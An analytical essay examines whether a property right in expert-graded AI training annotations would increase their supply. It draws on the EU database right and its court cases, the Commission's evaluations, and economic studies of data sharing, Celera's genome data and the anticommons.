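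With property rights, the company has to pay. If a creator doesn't share the common error at all and c is 1, each unit of her effort adds 1 to the precision. The company and the creator together gain the most when her effort is 1, because beyond that an extra unit costs more than it adds. But to get effort h, the company must pay a price of h on every unit, or h² in total. Its profit, h − h², is highest when h is 0.5, so it offers a price of 0.5 and gets half the ideal effort. The company gains 0.25 and the creator gains 0.125 after her costs, for a total of 0.375, compared with 0.5 at the ideal effort.

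The shortfall is smaller when creators share a strong common error. Their works overlap, so the value of extra effort falls quickly as the total rises. With very many identical creators, this value is proportional to 1/H², where H is total effort. At the ideal total, it equals the cost of extra effort, which is proportional to H, so H³ equals a constant. The company's payments rise twice as fast as the creators' costs, so it chooses a total at which H³ is half as large. Total effort is then about 79 percent of the ideal, which is the ideal divided by the cube root of 2.

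Dai and colleagues call the difference between 50 and 79 percent the "originality penalty." Original creators' effort falls further short of the ideal because the ideal level of effort is much higher for them. The penalty doesn't mean that they earn less per unit of effort.

The two versions differ on what causes the shortfall. The January paper attributes it to overlap between creators' works, with more overlap causing a larger shortfall. In the later equations, the shortfall is largest when there is no overlap, and it disappears if the company pays each creator the full value of her last unit of effort. The later paper still lists overlap as a cause, but in its equations the shortfall comes mostly from the company's power to set prices, and the right to refuse a sale doesn't give creators a second buyer.

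In the later paper, ordinary creators rely on AI models more as the models improve, and the common error grows. Their work adds less, the price stays low, and original creators may leave for other jobs. After that, even an unlimited supply of ordinary work can't raise the AI model's precision above a fixed ceiling. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision."

The proposed remedy is an intermediary that sells everyone's work together, somewhat like the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. It pays each creator the full value of her last unit of effort, which in the example raises the price to 1 and her effort to the ideal level. This alone would leave the company with no profit, so the intermediary adds fixed fees. If the creator gives back 0.3 as a fee, she keeps a gain of 0.2 after her costs and the company gains 0.3, so both do better than before.

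Dai and colleagues present this as a first step. The intermediary has to know how original each creator is and how hard she worked, and it would probably need an antitrust exemption. They also leave open whether creators would join voluntarily.

### From creative works to paid annotation

The assumption of shared errors applies fairly well to expert annotation. Physicians learn from the same guidelines, and in HealthBench the physician's identity explained very little of the variation in verdicts, so a fifth opinion on an easy case adds little. Reliance on AI applies too. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors aren't just using language models.

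Model developers have only some of the company's power over prices. Vendors like Mercor depend on a small group of these developers, but the developers compete with each other for the same specialists, and a cardiologist who dislikes the pay can see patients instead.

Premise 3 depends most on an assumption that doesn't hold for commissioned work. A company can copy a novel that someone wrote for readers, but to get a grade that a physician hasn't written yet, it has to pay her first or promise to pay her. Dai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a company may contract for work in advance even where it could lawfully take the finished product, and that this would work much like their property-rights case. So for commissioned annotations, the choice between free use and strong rights makes little difference to the expert's effort.

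The model also assumes that the company pays the same price for every unit of a creator's effort, but a developer that commissions annotations can set a quality standard and reject anything below it. In the example, the company could offer 0.6 for exactly one unit of effort and nothing for less. The creator would accept, because the effort costs her 0.5, and the company would gain 0.4 instead of 0.25. This would produce the ideal effort without an intermediary or a new right. It requires measuring quality, which the model already assumes companies can do, for example by using rubric scores.

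Finally, in this model, a creator who departs from the crowd is always closer to the truth, other things being equal. But a cardiologist who disagrees with all her colleagues may have noticed that a guideline is out of date, or she may be wrong. The originality penalty is therefore a weak reason to pay more for unusual judgments in general.

### When premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is most plausible for datasets like those in cases (b) and (d), where no single developer will pay the full cost but several together would. But a right leads to a new dataset only if it changes the vendor's decision. Suppose the vendor in case (b) expects to earn $1.25 million if its contracts and secrecy hold, and only $250,000 if the data leaks after the first sale. It breaks even when the chance that they hold is 75 percent. A right that raised this chance from 60 to 80 percent would lead to the dataset. One that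 raised it from 80 to 95 percent would only increase the vendor's expected profit on a dataset it would have made anyway, and one that raised it from 20 to 60 percent would still leave the vendor expecting a loss.

Copying may do a vendor little harm if its customers need the data quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Cuntz, Fink and Stamm, 2024) cites surveys in which companies often rated being first and keeping secrets as more important than patents for earning a return on innovation. Those surveys cover industrial research, not annotation, but questions that are hard for today's models soon become easy, so a developer that waits a year for a leaked copy may find that the grades no longer improve its model much.

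Cuntz and colleagues also distinguish data that takes dedicated resources to collect from data that arises as a by-product of other work. A property right can't be the reason for making by-product data. For example, doctors correct a model's draft replies in order to answer their patients, although a right might encourage a hospital to license the corrections.

If grading became cheaper, a property right would lead to even fewer new datasets. If language models did most of the grading and experts only checked it, the cost might fall from $100 to $10 an answer. The 10,000 grades would then cost $100,000, and every developer in cases (b) and (c) would be willing to order them alone.

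A new right would increase supply only if the dataset is expensive to make, moderately valuable to several developers, and slow to go out of date. Existing law and contracts must also protect the vendor too little for it to risk making the dataset, and the new right must prevent enough copying to change that. The most likely candidates are large sets of bare labels or scores that a vendor plans to sell widely, since copyright and secrecy protect those least. For the rest of the market, premise 3 is mostly false, because a customer has already agreed to pay or the vendor can sell to several customers under contract.

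## The European database right and its effect on database production

Premise 4 is that a property right would make datasets more profitable to produce, so producers would make more of them. Since the late 1990s, European Union member states have had a similar right, which lets companies that invest heavily in a database stop others from copying it, even if nothing in it is original enough for copyright. The United States considered such a right but never adopted it, so comparing the two database industries provides a rough test of the premise.

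### What the right covers

Sganga (2023), in *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*, describes the mixture of national laws that came before. British courts gave copyright to databases that had simply taken a lot of work to compile, which lawyers call the "sweat of the brow" approach. Sweden, Denmark and Finland had special protection for catalogs. Most other member states protected only databases that showed some intellectual creativity. In 1990 about half of Europe's online database services operated from Britain, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, saw this as a sign that strong protection helps the industry. (Britain also published in English and had a large financial sector that bought data, so the law may not have been the main reason.)

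The Commission's first proposal, in 1992, would have banned only "unfair" extraction from a database, and it included compulsory licences. The European Parliament changed "unfair" to "unauthorised", and the member states' governments removed the compulsory licences. By the time the Database Directive passed in 1996, the proposed rule against unfair conduct, similar to those Japan and South Korea adopted much later, had become a property right.

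The EU's Court of Justice quotes the main terms of the database right in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021). A maker gets the right by investing substantial money, time or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. The maker can then prevent others from extracting or re-utilising all or a substantial part of the contents. Extraction means copying them to another medium, even temporarily, and re-utilisation means making them available to the public. A part can be substantial because of its size or the investment that went into it. Lawful users may take insubstantial parts whatever their contract says, unless they do it so systematically that they harm the maker's normal business.

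Under the Directive, a developer that copies a vendor's labels onto its own servers to train a model has extracted them, even if nobody outside the company sees the file. The American bill of 2003 would probably not have covered this use. The right belongs to the database's maker, defined as whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing. That definition excludes subcontractors, so a physician who grades answers for an hourly wage would not qualify.

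Protection lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term. Sganga calls the right "potentially perpetual" for this reason. A vendor that kept checking its grades of chatbots' medical answers against new guidelines might keep them protected for decades, though few developers will want grades that old.

Only makers from the EU qualify for the right. Mercor, a San Francisco company, could not claim it for its catalog, although a European subsidiary that made the investment itself probably could. The right arises without registration, so there is no official list of protected databases, which makes the right's effect harder to measure.

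In 2019 the EU added two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns. Research organizations with lawful access to a database may copy it to mine it for scientific research. Anyone else with lawful access may copy it for mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. A vendor could therefore block commercial mining of a public sample by attaching a machine-readable notice. Neither exception would cover a developer that trained on a stolen file, because the developer would not have lawful access.

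### Why racing lists fell outside the right

The British Horseracing Board, which organized the sport in Britain, kept a database of horses, riders and races. According to CMS's *Database rights*, it cost about £4 million a year to run. The bookmaker William Hill put some of the race details on its betting website without a license, and the Board sued.

In November 2004 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that most of the Board's spending did not count towards the database right. In *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents* (2004), its press summary of this case and three about football fixtures, the court defined obtaining as seeking out and collecting existing materials, not making new ones. The Board decided when and where each race would take place and which horses would run, so it was creating the data in its lists. It also checked the identity of owners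 and jockeys before it entered a horse, but the court counted these checks as part of creating the data. In July 2005 the English Court of Appeal found for William Hill.

A company that creates its data can still get the right if it makes a separate substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting them. The football leagues failed this test because they knew their own fixture lists and needed to spend very little on finding or checking them.

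The distinction makes good economic sense. Only the racing authority could say which horses would run at 3:15, so a right over the list would have given it control of facts that nobody else could gather. It also had to draw up the list anyway to hold the race. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) observes that football leagues and racing companies have kept producing these data since they lost the case.

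A developer that wants to improve its chatbot's medical answers needs physicians' grades whether or not it can stop others from copying them. Commissioned annotations resemble the racing list in this way, but others can produce them independently, because other physicians can grade the same answers.

### Goals and opinions about goals

When a vendor pays a cardiologist to say which of two new answers is better, she looks at existing material but produces a judgment that didn't exist before. Whether this counts as creating or obtaining data depends on how courts treat people who record what they observe. The most useful case is *Football Dataco v. Sportradar*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2013.

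Football Dataco sent analysts, usually former professional players, to matches in England and Scotland. They described the match by telephone to someone who entered the details in a database. This cost £600,000 a season, according to Montagnon and Smith (2013) in *Liability of data providers and enablers for downloading infringing but undisplayed material*. The data included goals, cards and substitutions, as well as opinions about who was the best player or how bad a foul was. Sportradar used some of the data in its own live scores service. It argued that the data did not exist until someone recorded them, so the analysts were creating data and Football Dataco had no right in them.

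The judges rejected this argument. In the lower court, Mr Justice Floyd had ruled that facts about events outside the recorder's control are obtained, not created. Pinsent Masons quotes him as saying that the leagues "do no more than provide the environment in which the goals can be scored." On appeal, Sir Robin Jacob wrote that "only a metaphysicist" would say a goal isn't scored until the analyst reports it. But he added that if a spectator offers the opinion that it could be the goal of the month, "that is his creation."

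A preference label is similar to a choice of goal of the month. A physician who prefers answer A to answer B is giving her opinion, and paying her for it looks like an investment in creating data. So does paying her to write a critique or a rubric.

Some verdicts under a rubric are closer to goals in a football match. Whether an answer to the insulin question refers the patient to a clinician for dosing is a fact about a text that the physician did not write, so recording it could count as obtaining data. The argument is weaker when the criterion calls for medical judgment, such as whether the safety instructions are adequate. Chatbot answers also have no equivalent of the referee who decides whether a goal counts, and HealthBench's physicians split on more than a fifth of their verdicts.

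The table applies these cases to work a vendor might pay for. No court seems to have ruled on expert annotations, so the right-hand column is an estimate.

| Work | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two new answers | Creating data |
| Writing a rubric or critique | Creating data |
| Recording whether an answer mentions needles | Arguably obtaining |
| Buying grades that hospitals already hold | Obtaining |
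| A second opinion before the vendor accepts a grade | Probably creating |
| An independent audit of a finished set of grades | Verifying |
| Building an index and a search tool | Presenting |

Second opinions are hard to classify. They improve accuracy, as an audit does, but the Court of Justice treated the racing authority's early checks as part of creating the list. If a vendor had three physicians grade every answer and kept the majority verdict, all three physicians' wages might count as creation. The vendor would have a better claim to the database right if it collected single grades first and paid two more physicians to check them a month later, although the finished data might be identical.

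Suppose the vendor of the $1 million cardiology dataset spends $900,000 on new grades, $60,000 on a later audit and $40,000 on organizing the file. Only the $100,000 spent on the audit and organization counts toward the right, and it is uncertain whether that is substantial. In *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*, Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2018) call the notion of substantial investment one of the Directive's most problematic provisions.

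If the $100,000 is enough, the vendor can probably stop someone from copying the whole file, including the grades. Vendors would then have a reason to pay for audits, which could make their data more accurate. But someone who copied only the grades might escape liability. Jacob discussed a scholar who compiles every reference to lawyers in Dickens and adds his own commentary. The database right would protect the collected references but not the commentary, though the commentary might have copyright. Similarly, if a vendor gathered 10,000 questions from hospitals and had physicians grade the answers, its right would cover the questions better than the grades. That may be enough protection when the questions are secret, since the grades mean little without them, but it would be useless if the questions were already public.

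The European database right favors a company that collects existing judgments over one that pays for new ones. Mercor's recent offer to buy contractors' old work documents would fit the right much better than its ordinary business of commissioning rubrics. The incentive argument is mainly about new judgments, so following it would mean protecting spending on creating them, which the Court of Justice excluded.

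*Football Dataco* also shows how broad the right is once it applies. The betting website Stan James linked to Sportradar's scores, and its customers' computers downloaded the data in encrypted form. The court held that the customers had infringed, although they didn't know where the scores came from and never saw most of them, and that Stan James was jointly liable. A start-up that innocently downloads a renamed file of protected annotations could also infringe, though it might not be liable under trade secret law. 11 South Square's *Football Dataco Ltd & ors v Sportradar & ors* (2013) says the ruling extended the right to an "enormously wide range of activities". But EU courts don't have to follow the ruling, and Britain now has its own version of the right.

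Football Dataco had planted errors in its data, and some of them appeared in Sportradar's service, which made the copying easier to prove than usual. An annotation vendor could do the same, preferably with invented questions, because false grades might train a model to give wrong medical answers.

### Copying that threatens the investment

CV-Online ran a Latvian website where employers advertised jobs. Melons ran a search engine that copied the contents of several such sites, let people search them together, and linked to the original advertisements. CV-Online sued, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that Melons was extracting and re-utilising the database. Under the older cases, that might have been enough for CV-Online to win, but the court added that CV-Online could prohibit the copying only if it endangered the company's chance of recovering its investment through the normal operation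 of the database. The court wanted a fair balance between database makers and people who build new products from the information in databases, and it noted that search engines like Melons's make that information easier to find.

For an annotation catalog, this test would distinguish between uses that the Directive's text treats alike. A rival that resold the cardiology grades would take the vendor's customers, so the vendor could stop it. A developer that trained on a copy instead of buying a $250,000 licence would also reduce the vendor's income. A university group that could not have afforded a licence would do the vendor much less harm, unless it published the grades.

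Commissioned data fits the test less easily. A developer that orders rubrics for its own use doesn't plan to earn money from the rubrics directly. It recovers their cost through chatbot subscriptions, if at all, and a court might not regard this as the normal operation of a database. The vendor has already been paid, and it probably isn't the maker of data it was commissioned to produce.

Derclaye and Husovec, in *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0*, say the judgment changes the direction of the database right. The judgment brings European law closer to premise 3, since a maker now has to show that copying threatens its ability to recover its investment. It also makes the right less predictable. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment* (2022) considered adding a similar test to the Directive and warned that makers unsure of their protection might stop publishing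 their databases.

### The directory counts

The Commission has evaluated the Directive twice. Because nobody registers the right, it relied on the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial reference work that lists databases from around the world. Its first evaluation, the European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), found these numbers of entries from the EU:

| Year | EU entries |
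|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,092 |
| 2001 | 4,085 |
| 2004 | 3,095 |

Member states had to put the Directive into national law by the start of 1998, and all had done so by 2001. Database entries rose by 32 percent from 1998 to 2001 and then fell by 24 percent, leaving three more than in 1998. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on production and doubted that the industry needed it to thrive. It listed four options, including abolishing the right, but left the law unchanged.

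The second evaluation, in 2018, compared Europe with the United States. Between 2002 and 2004, the European share of the directory's entries fell from 33 to 24 percent, while the American share rose from 62 to 72 percent. The number of American databases for each European one therefore rose from about 1.9 to 3. In 2013 it was 3.1, with 14,604 American databases and 4,684 European ones. Europe had stopped falling behind, but it had not caught up with the United States, as the Directive had aimed to help it do. The Commission again found no proven impact on production, but this time it cautioned that there was little evidence.

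### What the counts can show

The directory counts titles, so a list of 500 wine merchants and a collection of every German court decision are one entry each. If two publishers merged their databases and doubled the contents, the count could fall by one. An increase in accuracy wouldn't change the count. The directory also covers commercial publishing much better than the rest of the data economy. But the Commission thinks this fits the right reasonably well, because publishers are the main companies that collect outside information to sell it.

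Because the database right isn't registered, researchers can't tell which of the entries have it. The count of European databases therefore includes some that would have failed the test of substantial investment and others that had copyright anyway.

The rise and fall in European entries also roughly matches the boom in internet companies around 2000 and the crash that followed. Companies may have launched databases in 2000 because investors were funding them, and closed them in 2003 because the funding had stopped. The crash hit American companies too, so it would explain the falling European share only if it did more damage to European producers, which is possible. The comparison of shares also starts in 2002, after the right was in force across the EU, so it doesn't cover the period when the right was introduced.

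The racing judgment of November 2004 then made the right much narrower. Before it, many producers could reasonably believe that the right covered data they created, and an English trial judge had agreed with the Horseracing Board in 2001. European entries still rose sharply from 2004 to 2008, although the narrower right should have reduced production if stronger protection leads to more databases. The Commission attributes the rise to publishers moving their databases online. This is probably right, and it shows how easily a change in technology can hide the effect of a change in law.

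Earlier national laws make the effect even harder to find. Before 1998, British producers had copyright in laboriously compiled databases. The Directive raised the standard for copyright and gave them a 15-year right in exchange, so their protection may have become weaker overall. Suppose the new right increased production by 20 percent in countries that had not protected such databases and had no effect in Britain. If Britain made half of Europe's databases, the European total would rise by only 10 percent. A better test would compare Britain and the Nordic countries, which already protected such databases, with the rest of the EU before and after the Directive.

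Even a well-designed count would have trouble detecting a small effect. If the right had raised production in 2004 by 5 percent, it would have accounted for about 147 of the 3,095 entries, while the total had just fallen by 990 in three years for other reasons. A very large effect is less likely to have been missed. If the right had doubled European production, for example, the gap with the United States should have narrowed at some point.

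### What producers and users told the Commission

For the study behind the second evaluation, Fisher and colleagues received 171 responses to an online survey, 105 of them from makers and users of databases. Most of the makers said the Directive had not influenced their decisions to collect or generate data, set up a database, or verify its contents.

Results were more favorable to the right in a separate public consultation, where 50.8 percent of database owners agreed that it encouraged investment in advanced information processing or stimulated database production. Among all respondents, including users, 41.3 percent agreed and 45.2 percent disagreed.

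The two results are compatible. The survey asked makers about their own decisions, while the consultation asked for opinions about the right's general effects. A publisher can believe the right encourages investment without being able to name a database it would have cancelled without it. The survey is better evidence for premise 4 because it is closer to what companies actually did. Owners who answered the consultation also knew that the Commission might abolish the right, so they had a reason to praise it. The consultation received only 113 responses, and publishers were the largest group among respondents who named their sector.

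The survey could still underestimate the effect. A company that has had legal protection for 20 years may not think about it when planning a new product, just as a shopkeeper may not think about the law against theft when ordering stock, but would order less if theft became legal. On the other hand, a company can't rely on the right without knowing about it, and Fisher and colleagues found that many users were unfamiliar with the Directive. Copiers who have never heard of the right aren't deterred by it, and some makers had concluded that qualifying wasn't worth the investment. Much earlier, the library association EBLIDA's *Response to Commission evaluation of EU rules on databases* (2006) stated that Europe had coped with the Directive's wide scope by "almost totally ignoring it."

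Publishers disagree with the sceptical reading. In 2005 they told the Commission that the right was crucial to their continued success, and most respondents to its industry survey said the right had increased legal certainty and reduced protection costs. In 2018 database owners argued that their contracts bind their customers, but that they need the right against outsiders who copy a database without signing anything, for example by scraping a website.

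Annotation vendors have the same problem with leaked files. But a right can help publishers win lawsuits against scrapers without leading to new databases. The experts the Commission consulted reported that people drafting licences generally ignore the right and that it matters mainly once a dispute has begun.

Winning a case may also be expensive. Database makers at a workshop for the 2018 study complained about the cost of proving that their data had been copied when the copier had reformatted them or merged them with other data. Developers routinely reformat and merge annotations before training.

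Of the users in the consultation who had an opinion, 63.5 percent thought that the costs of the Directive outweighed its benefits. In the online survey, however, 48 percent of users reported no additional costs and none reported high ones. The Commission found no case in which the right had prevented access to important data on a significant scale. Users worried more about prices and contract terms than about the right itself, and their main complaint about the right was that it sometimes made licensing more complicated.

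This finding is reassuring about the European right, but it doesn't apply to a stronger right in annotations. The Commission gave the 2004 judgments as one likely reason the right had not locked up data, since they left created data outside it. A right that protected physicians' grades would have to cover created data, which would remove that safeguard.

### Reform since 2018

Fisher and colleagues recommended that the Commission at least consider abolishing the right. If it kept the right, they suggested a five-year term that makers could renew as often as they liked, provided they registered the database and deposited a copy. Five years would suit annotations better than 15, because the questions quickly become too easy for newer models. A register would also have given researchers a list of protected databases to study.

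Some experts proposed a stricter rule that would grant the right only to makers who could show that they would not have invested without it. This would spare the public from paying for databases that would exist anyway. But courts would have to decide what a company would have done without the right, and the main evidence would be the company's own forecasts.

The EU has adopted neither idea, but it has limited the right for one type of data. Under Article 43 of the Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data from connected devices, the database right does not apply to data obtained from or generated by such a device or a related service. EU Law Analysis (2024) points out that the Act does this without expressly amending the Directive. The rule, which took effect in September 2025, reflects the view in the Commission's 2022 study that companies may need no further incentive to produce machine-generated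 data.

Article 43 will seldom affect expert annotations. Blood sugar readings from a patient's connected glucose monitor would fall outside the database right, but a physician's grades of a chatbot's advice about the readings normally would not. The Act's explanatory notes, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 112*, confirm that databases outside its scope can still qualify under the old conditions, but the grades would still have to pass the test from the racing case.

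OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on copyright reform in May and may propose legislation in 2027. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament in July that it was examining the text-mining exceptions. If lawmakers narrowed those exceptions, AI developers would need permission for more of the databases they copy, and existing database rights would become more valuable without any change to the Database Directive.

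### What is left of premise 4

The European right may not have raised producers' returns. Many users didn't know about it, licences rarely mentioned it, and copying was hard to prove. Boiko (2026) argues in a student paper, *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union*, that AI developers still regularly use databases while paying their owners little or nothing. If the right hardly raised anyone's income, the flat production figures are weak evidence of how producers would respond to a real increase.

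Higher returns might still lead to more data, but this gives little support to a new law, because lawmakers can't guarantee that a right they create will bring in more money. A right in annotations would face the same problems of awareness and proof as the database right. Copying would also be harder to detect than it is on a website of football scores, because developers train in private.

The Commission found no proven effect, but the data are too crude to rule out a modest increase in production, or an increase among a few types of publishers. They do count against the stronger claim that a database industry needs such a right to prosper, because the American industry, measured by number of titles, grew to three times the size of Europe's without one.

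The evidence is even weaker for annotations. Since 2004, the right has mostly protected the collection of existing information, so Europe has little experience with a secure right in newly created judgments. If the right had no detectable effect on publishers, who usually compile a database before they have subscribers, it would probably have even less effect on grades that a buyer has already commissioned. Vendors that build catalogs at their own risk are more like publishers, and for them premise 4 remains plausible but unproven.

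## How ownership affects the reuse of data

A property right could lead vendors to make a few more datasets and still do harm overall, because owners could also block or charge for the use of existing data. Premise 6 is that the gain from the added data would exceed the loss from these restrictions. Nobody seems to have measured that loss for expert annotations, but economists have studied similar losses for consumer data and human genes.

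### Why firms hoard data

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) models an economy in which every firm could learn from every other firm's data. In one of its examples, each mile a customer drives in a Tesla produces data that can make Tesla's self-driving software safer. Waymo could use the same data to improve its own software, and Tesla would still have all of it.

In the simplest version, a firm's output Y depends on its labor L and the data D it can use:

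$$Y = D^{\eta} L$$

The exponent η measures how much a firm's output depends on data. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06, based partly on a guess that data accounts for about 5 percent of the economy. With this value, doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4 percent.

If Tesla owns its customers' data, it can earn money by selling some to Waymo, but each sale makes it more likely that a competitor will replace Tesla. In the main numerical example in Jones and Tonetti's *Consumers should own their data*, a firm that sold all its data would be replaced at a rate of 20 percent a year. The firm therefore sells only 13 percent, which keeps the rate at about 0.3 percent. This is too little for society as a whole because, as they explain, when a firm fails, another takes over and makes its product.

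Drivers who own their data have no reason to protect Tesla from Waymo, so they sell to both. They hold some data back for privacy, which firms ignore when they use their own customers' data. The table compares these outcomes with the best possible one. A welfare score of 92.5 means people are as well off as they would be in the best case if they consumed 7.5 percent less.

| Who controls the data | Share sold to other firms | Welfare (best case = 100) |
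|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100 |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5 |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5 |
| Nobody may sell | 0% | 39.6 |

The exact welfare scores depend on the version of the paper, but the ranking hardly changes. In slides from March 2020, Jones and Tonetti give scores of 98.9 for consumer ownership, 89.2 for firm ownership and 34.3 for a ban on sharing. When they varied the assumptions about privacy and competition, firm ownership sometimes came out ahead, by less than 1 percent, if firms had little fear of being replaced.

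The loss from a ban is huge largely because the example has about 100,000 firms. Under the formula above, 100,000 times as much data roughly doubles a firm's output. If five AI developers pooled their data, each would have five times as much, which would raise its output by about 10 percent. A ban on sharing annotations among them would therefore cause a much smaller loss than the one in the table.

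Jones and Tonetti present the numbers as an illustration, not a formal calibration to the American economy. Their model assumes that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. They suggest that it fits a single industry such as radiology better than the whole economy, since a carmaker may learn very little from a supermarket's sales. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the conclusions depend on how the model defines data and rivalry.

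### How annotations differ from driving data

Tesla's customers produce driving data as a by-product of driving, regardless of who owns it, so Jones and Tonetti's model provides little evidence on whether ownership would encourage anyone to produce more data for its own sake. A physician's rubric, by contrast, exists only because someone paid her to write it. The model's results are therefore evidence about the loss in premise 6, but evidence about the gain has to come from elsewhere.

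Privacy also matters less for annotations. A driver may not want strangers to know where she goes, but a physician's preference for answer A reveals little about the physician. The patient's question may still reveal a lot about the patient. Overall, there is less reason to withhold annotations, so the best amount of sharing is probably higher than 56 percent.

Hoarding is a problem for annotations that a developer owns. In the earlier example, the 2,000 diabetes rubrics are worth $200,000 less to the developer if every rival has them. Suppose there are four rivals, and each would pay $40,000 for a copy. The developer would earn $160,000 from selling to all of them, which is less than the $200,000 it would lose, so it keeps the rubrics to itself. But most of the $200,000 would be business that moved to its rivals, which isn't a loss to society, and the rivals' customers would have received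 better medical answers.

A vendor has much less reason than a developer to hoard data because it doesn't compete with the developers that buy from it. It resembles the firms in the model that don't fear replacement, and it will usually sell to anyone who pays. So a right held by vendors would probably block less reuse than one held by developers, unless a developer pays extra for exclusivity, as AI labs sometimes do for training environments.

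The model's case for letting drivers own their data doesn't extend to physicians and their annotations. Consumer ownership works in the model because consumers can't commit to selling to only one firm. If they could, Tesla might buy exclusive rights to the data when it sells the car. Physicians routinely commit to one firm when they sign a vendor's contract, so a right that started with them would end up with the vendor.

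### Celera's genes

Evidence from genetics gives a better idea of how much reuse an owner's terms can prevent. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, set out to sequence the human genome faster than the publicly funded Human Genome Project. In 2001 it published a draft of the genome and used contracts to protect the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could view the data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialize it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and nonprofit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. A company that wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. This protection ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

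*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

Some of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately sequenced genes of known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, which left Celera with genes that were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, and in a separate test followed the same genes before and after they became free. Across her tests, she estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

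Her third test uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene don't predict which year it was released. Scientists published more on the first group in 2002, but the second group caught up in publications per year after its release. Through 2009, however, a smaller share of the second group had a known link to a disease or other trait. The results are consistent with each extra year of protection causing a permanent one-year delay in research.

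Such short-lived terms had a surprisingly large effect, especially since academics could use the data for noncommercial research without paying. Williams suggests several reasons. One scientist wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students. Many academics hoped that their research would have commercial uses. And a drug company that wanted a licence might have to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing its own products.

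The study has two important limits. Scientists may have switched from Celera's genes to others, in which case total research fell by less than 20 to 30 percent. Williams also measured only the harm from Celera's terms, not any benefit from its entry, which may have sped up the sequencing of the genome. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If the prospect of selling protected data brought Celera in, its terms may have done more good than harm.

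### Why gene patents had no similar effect

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, reached a very different result for patents on human genes. On average, the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later scientific research or commercial investment. The study traced the gene sequences named in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so a simple comparison with unpatented genes would be misleading. One approach therefore compares genes in successful applications with genes in failed ones, and another uses the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others.

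The most likely explanation is that a patent doesn't hide the sequence. Patent applications normally become public, so scientists can read the sequence without signing a contract, and many then use it without asking permission. Walsh, Arora and Cohen (2003), in *Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation*, interviewed 70 people at companies and universities and found that such infringement was a common way of coping with patents, often because people informally assumed that research was exempt. Celera's users, by contrast, had to accept its terms before they saw the data.

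The comparisons also differ. Williams compared Celera's genes with genes on which the public project had never placed restrictions. Sampat and Williams used genes in failed patent applications as their comparison. Those genes may still be covered by someone else's patent, or researchers may have avoided them while the applications were pending. If so, Sampat and Williams would find a smaller difference even if patents in general discouraged some work.

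Annotation catalogs currently resemble Celera's database. Vendors keep their files behind accounts, and customers must sign an agreement before getting them. In principle, a property right could make annotations more like patented genes, because a vendor that could sue any copier might feel safe enough to publish its data. Researchers could then study the labels even if they needed a licence to train on them. But infringement would still be hard to detect, so most vendors would probably keep their files locked and use the right as extra protection.

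### Twenty licences for one training set

Researchers often want to combine several datasets. Suppose a university group is building a broad medical training set from 20 collections of preference labels, each with a different owner. If each owner independently agrees to the reuse with probability 0.95, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. With five owners, it would be 77 percent.

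A resource can go to waste when too many people can block its use. The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg called this problem the "tragedy of the anticommons" in a 1998 article on biomedical research. In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, a resource wears out because too many people can use it.

The project could also fail because the 20 owners' total price is too high, even if none of them refuses. If the combined set is worth $1 million and each owner asks for $60,000, the licences cost $1.2 million. Each owner thinks their own price is modest, but the group gives up and nobody gets paid.

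Heller and Eisenberg gave three reasons why such negotiations fail in biomedicine, and all three could apply to annotations. Having many owners makes the paperwork expensive. The owners are different kinds of institution and want different things, as a hospital, a start-up and a university would with annotations. Nobody knows what each piece is worth, so owners may ask for too much. One of the best-known examples is golden rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, which involved as many as 70 pieces of intellectual property and 15 pieces of technical property spread over 31 institutions.

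But golden rice also shows that people can get around the problem, since its inventors obtained free licences for humanitarian use from the main companies involved. Most of the people Walsh and colleagues interviewed about drug research could not name a valuable project that had stopped because of patents on research tools. Companies took licences, invented around patents, challenged them in court or used public alternatives. Patents still caused delays, and some scientists moved to topics with fewer patents. The interviews also gave some evidence that patents on genetic tests interfered with university research. They could also have missed projects that nobody started.

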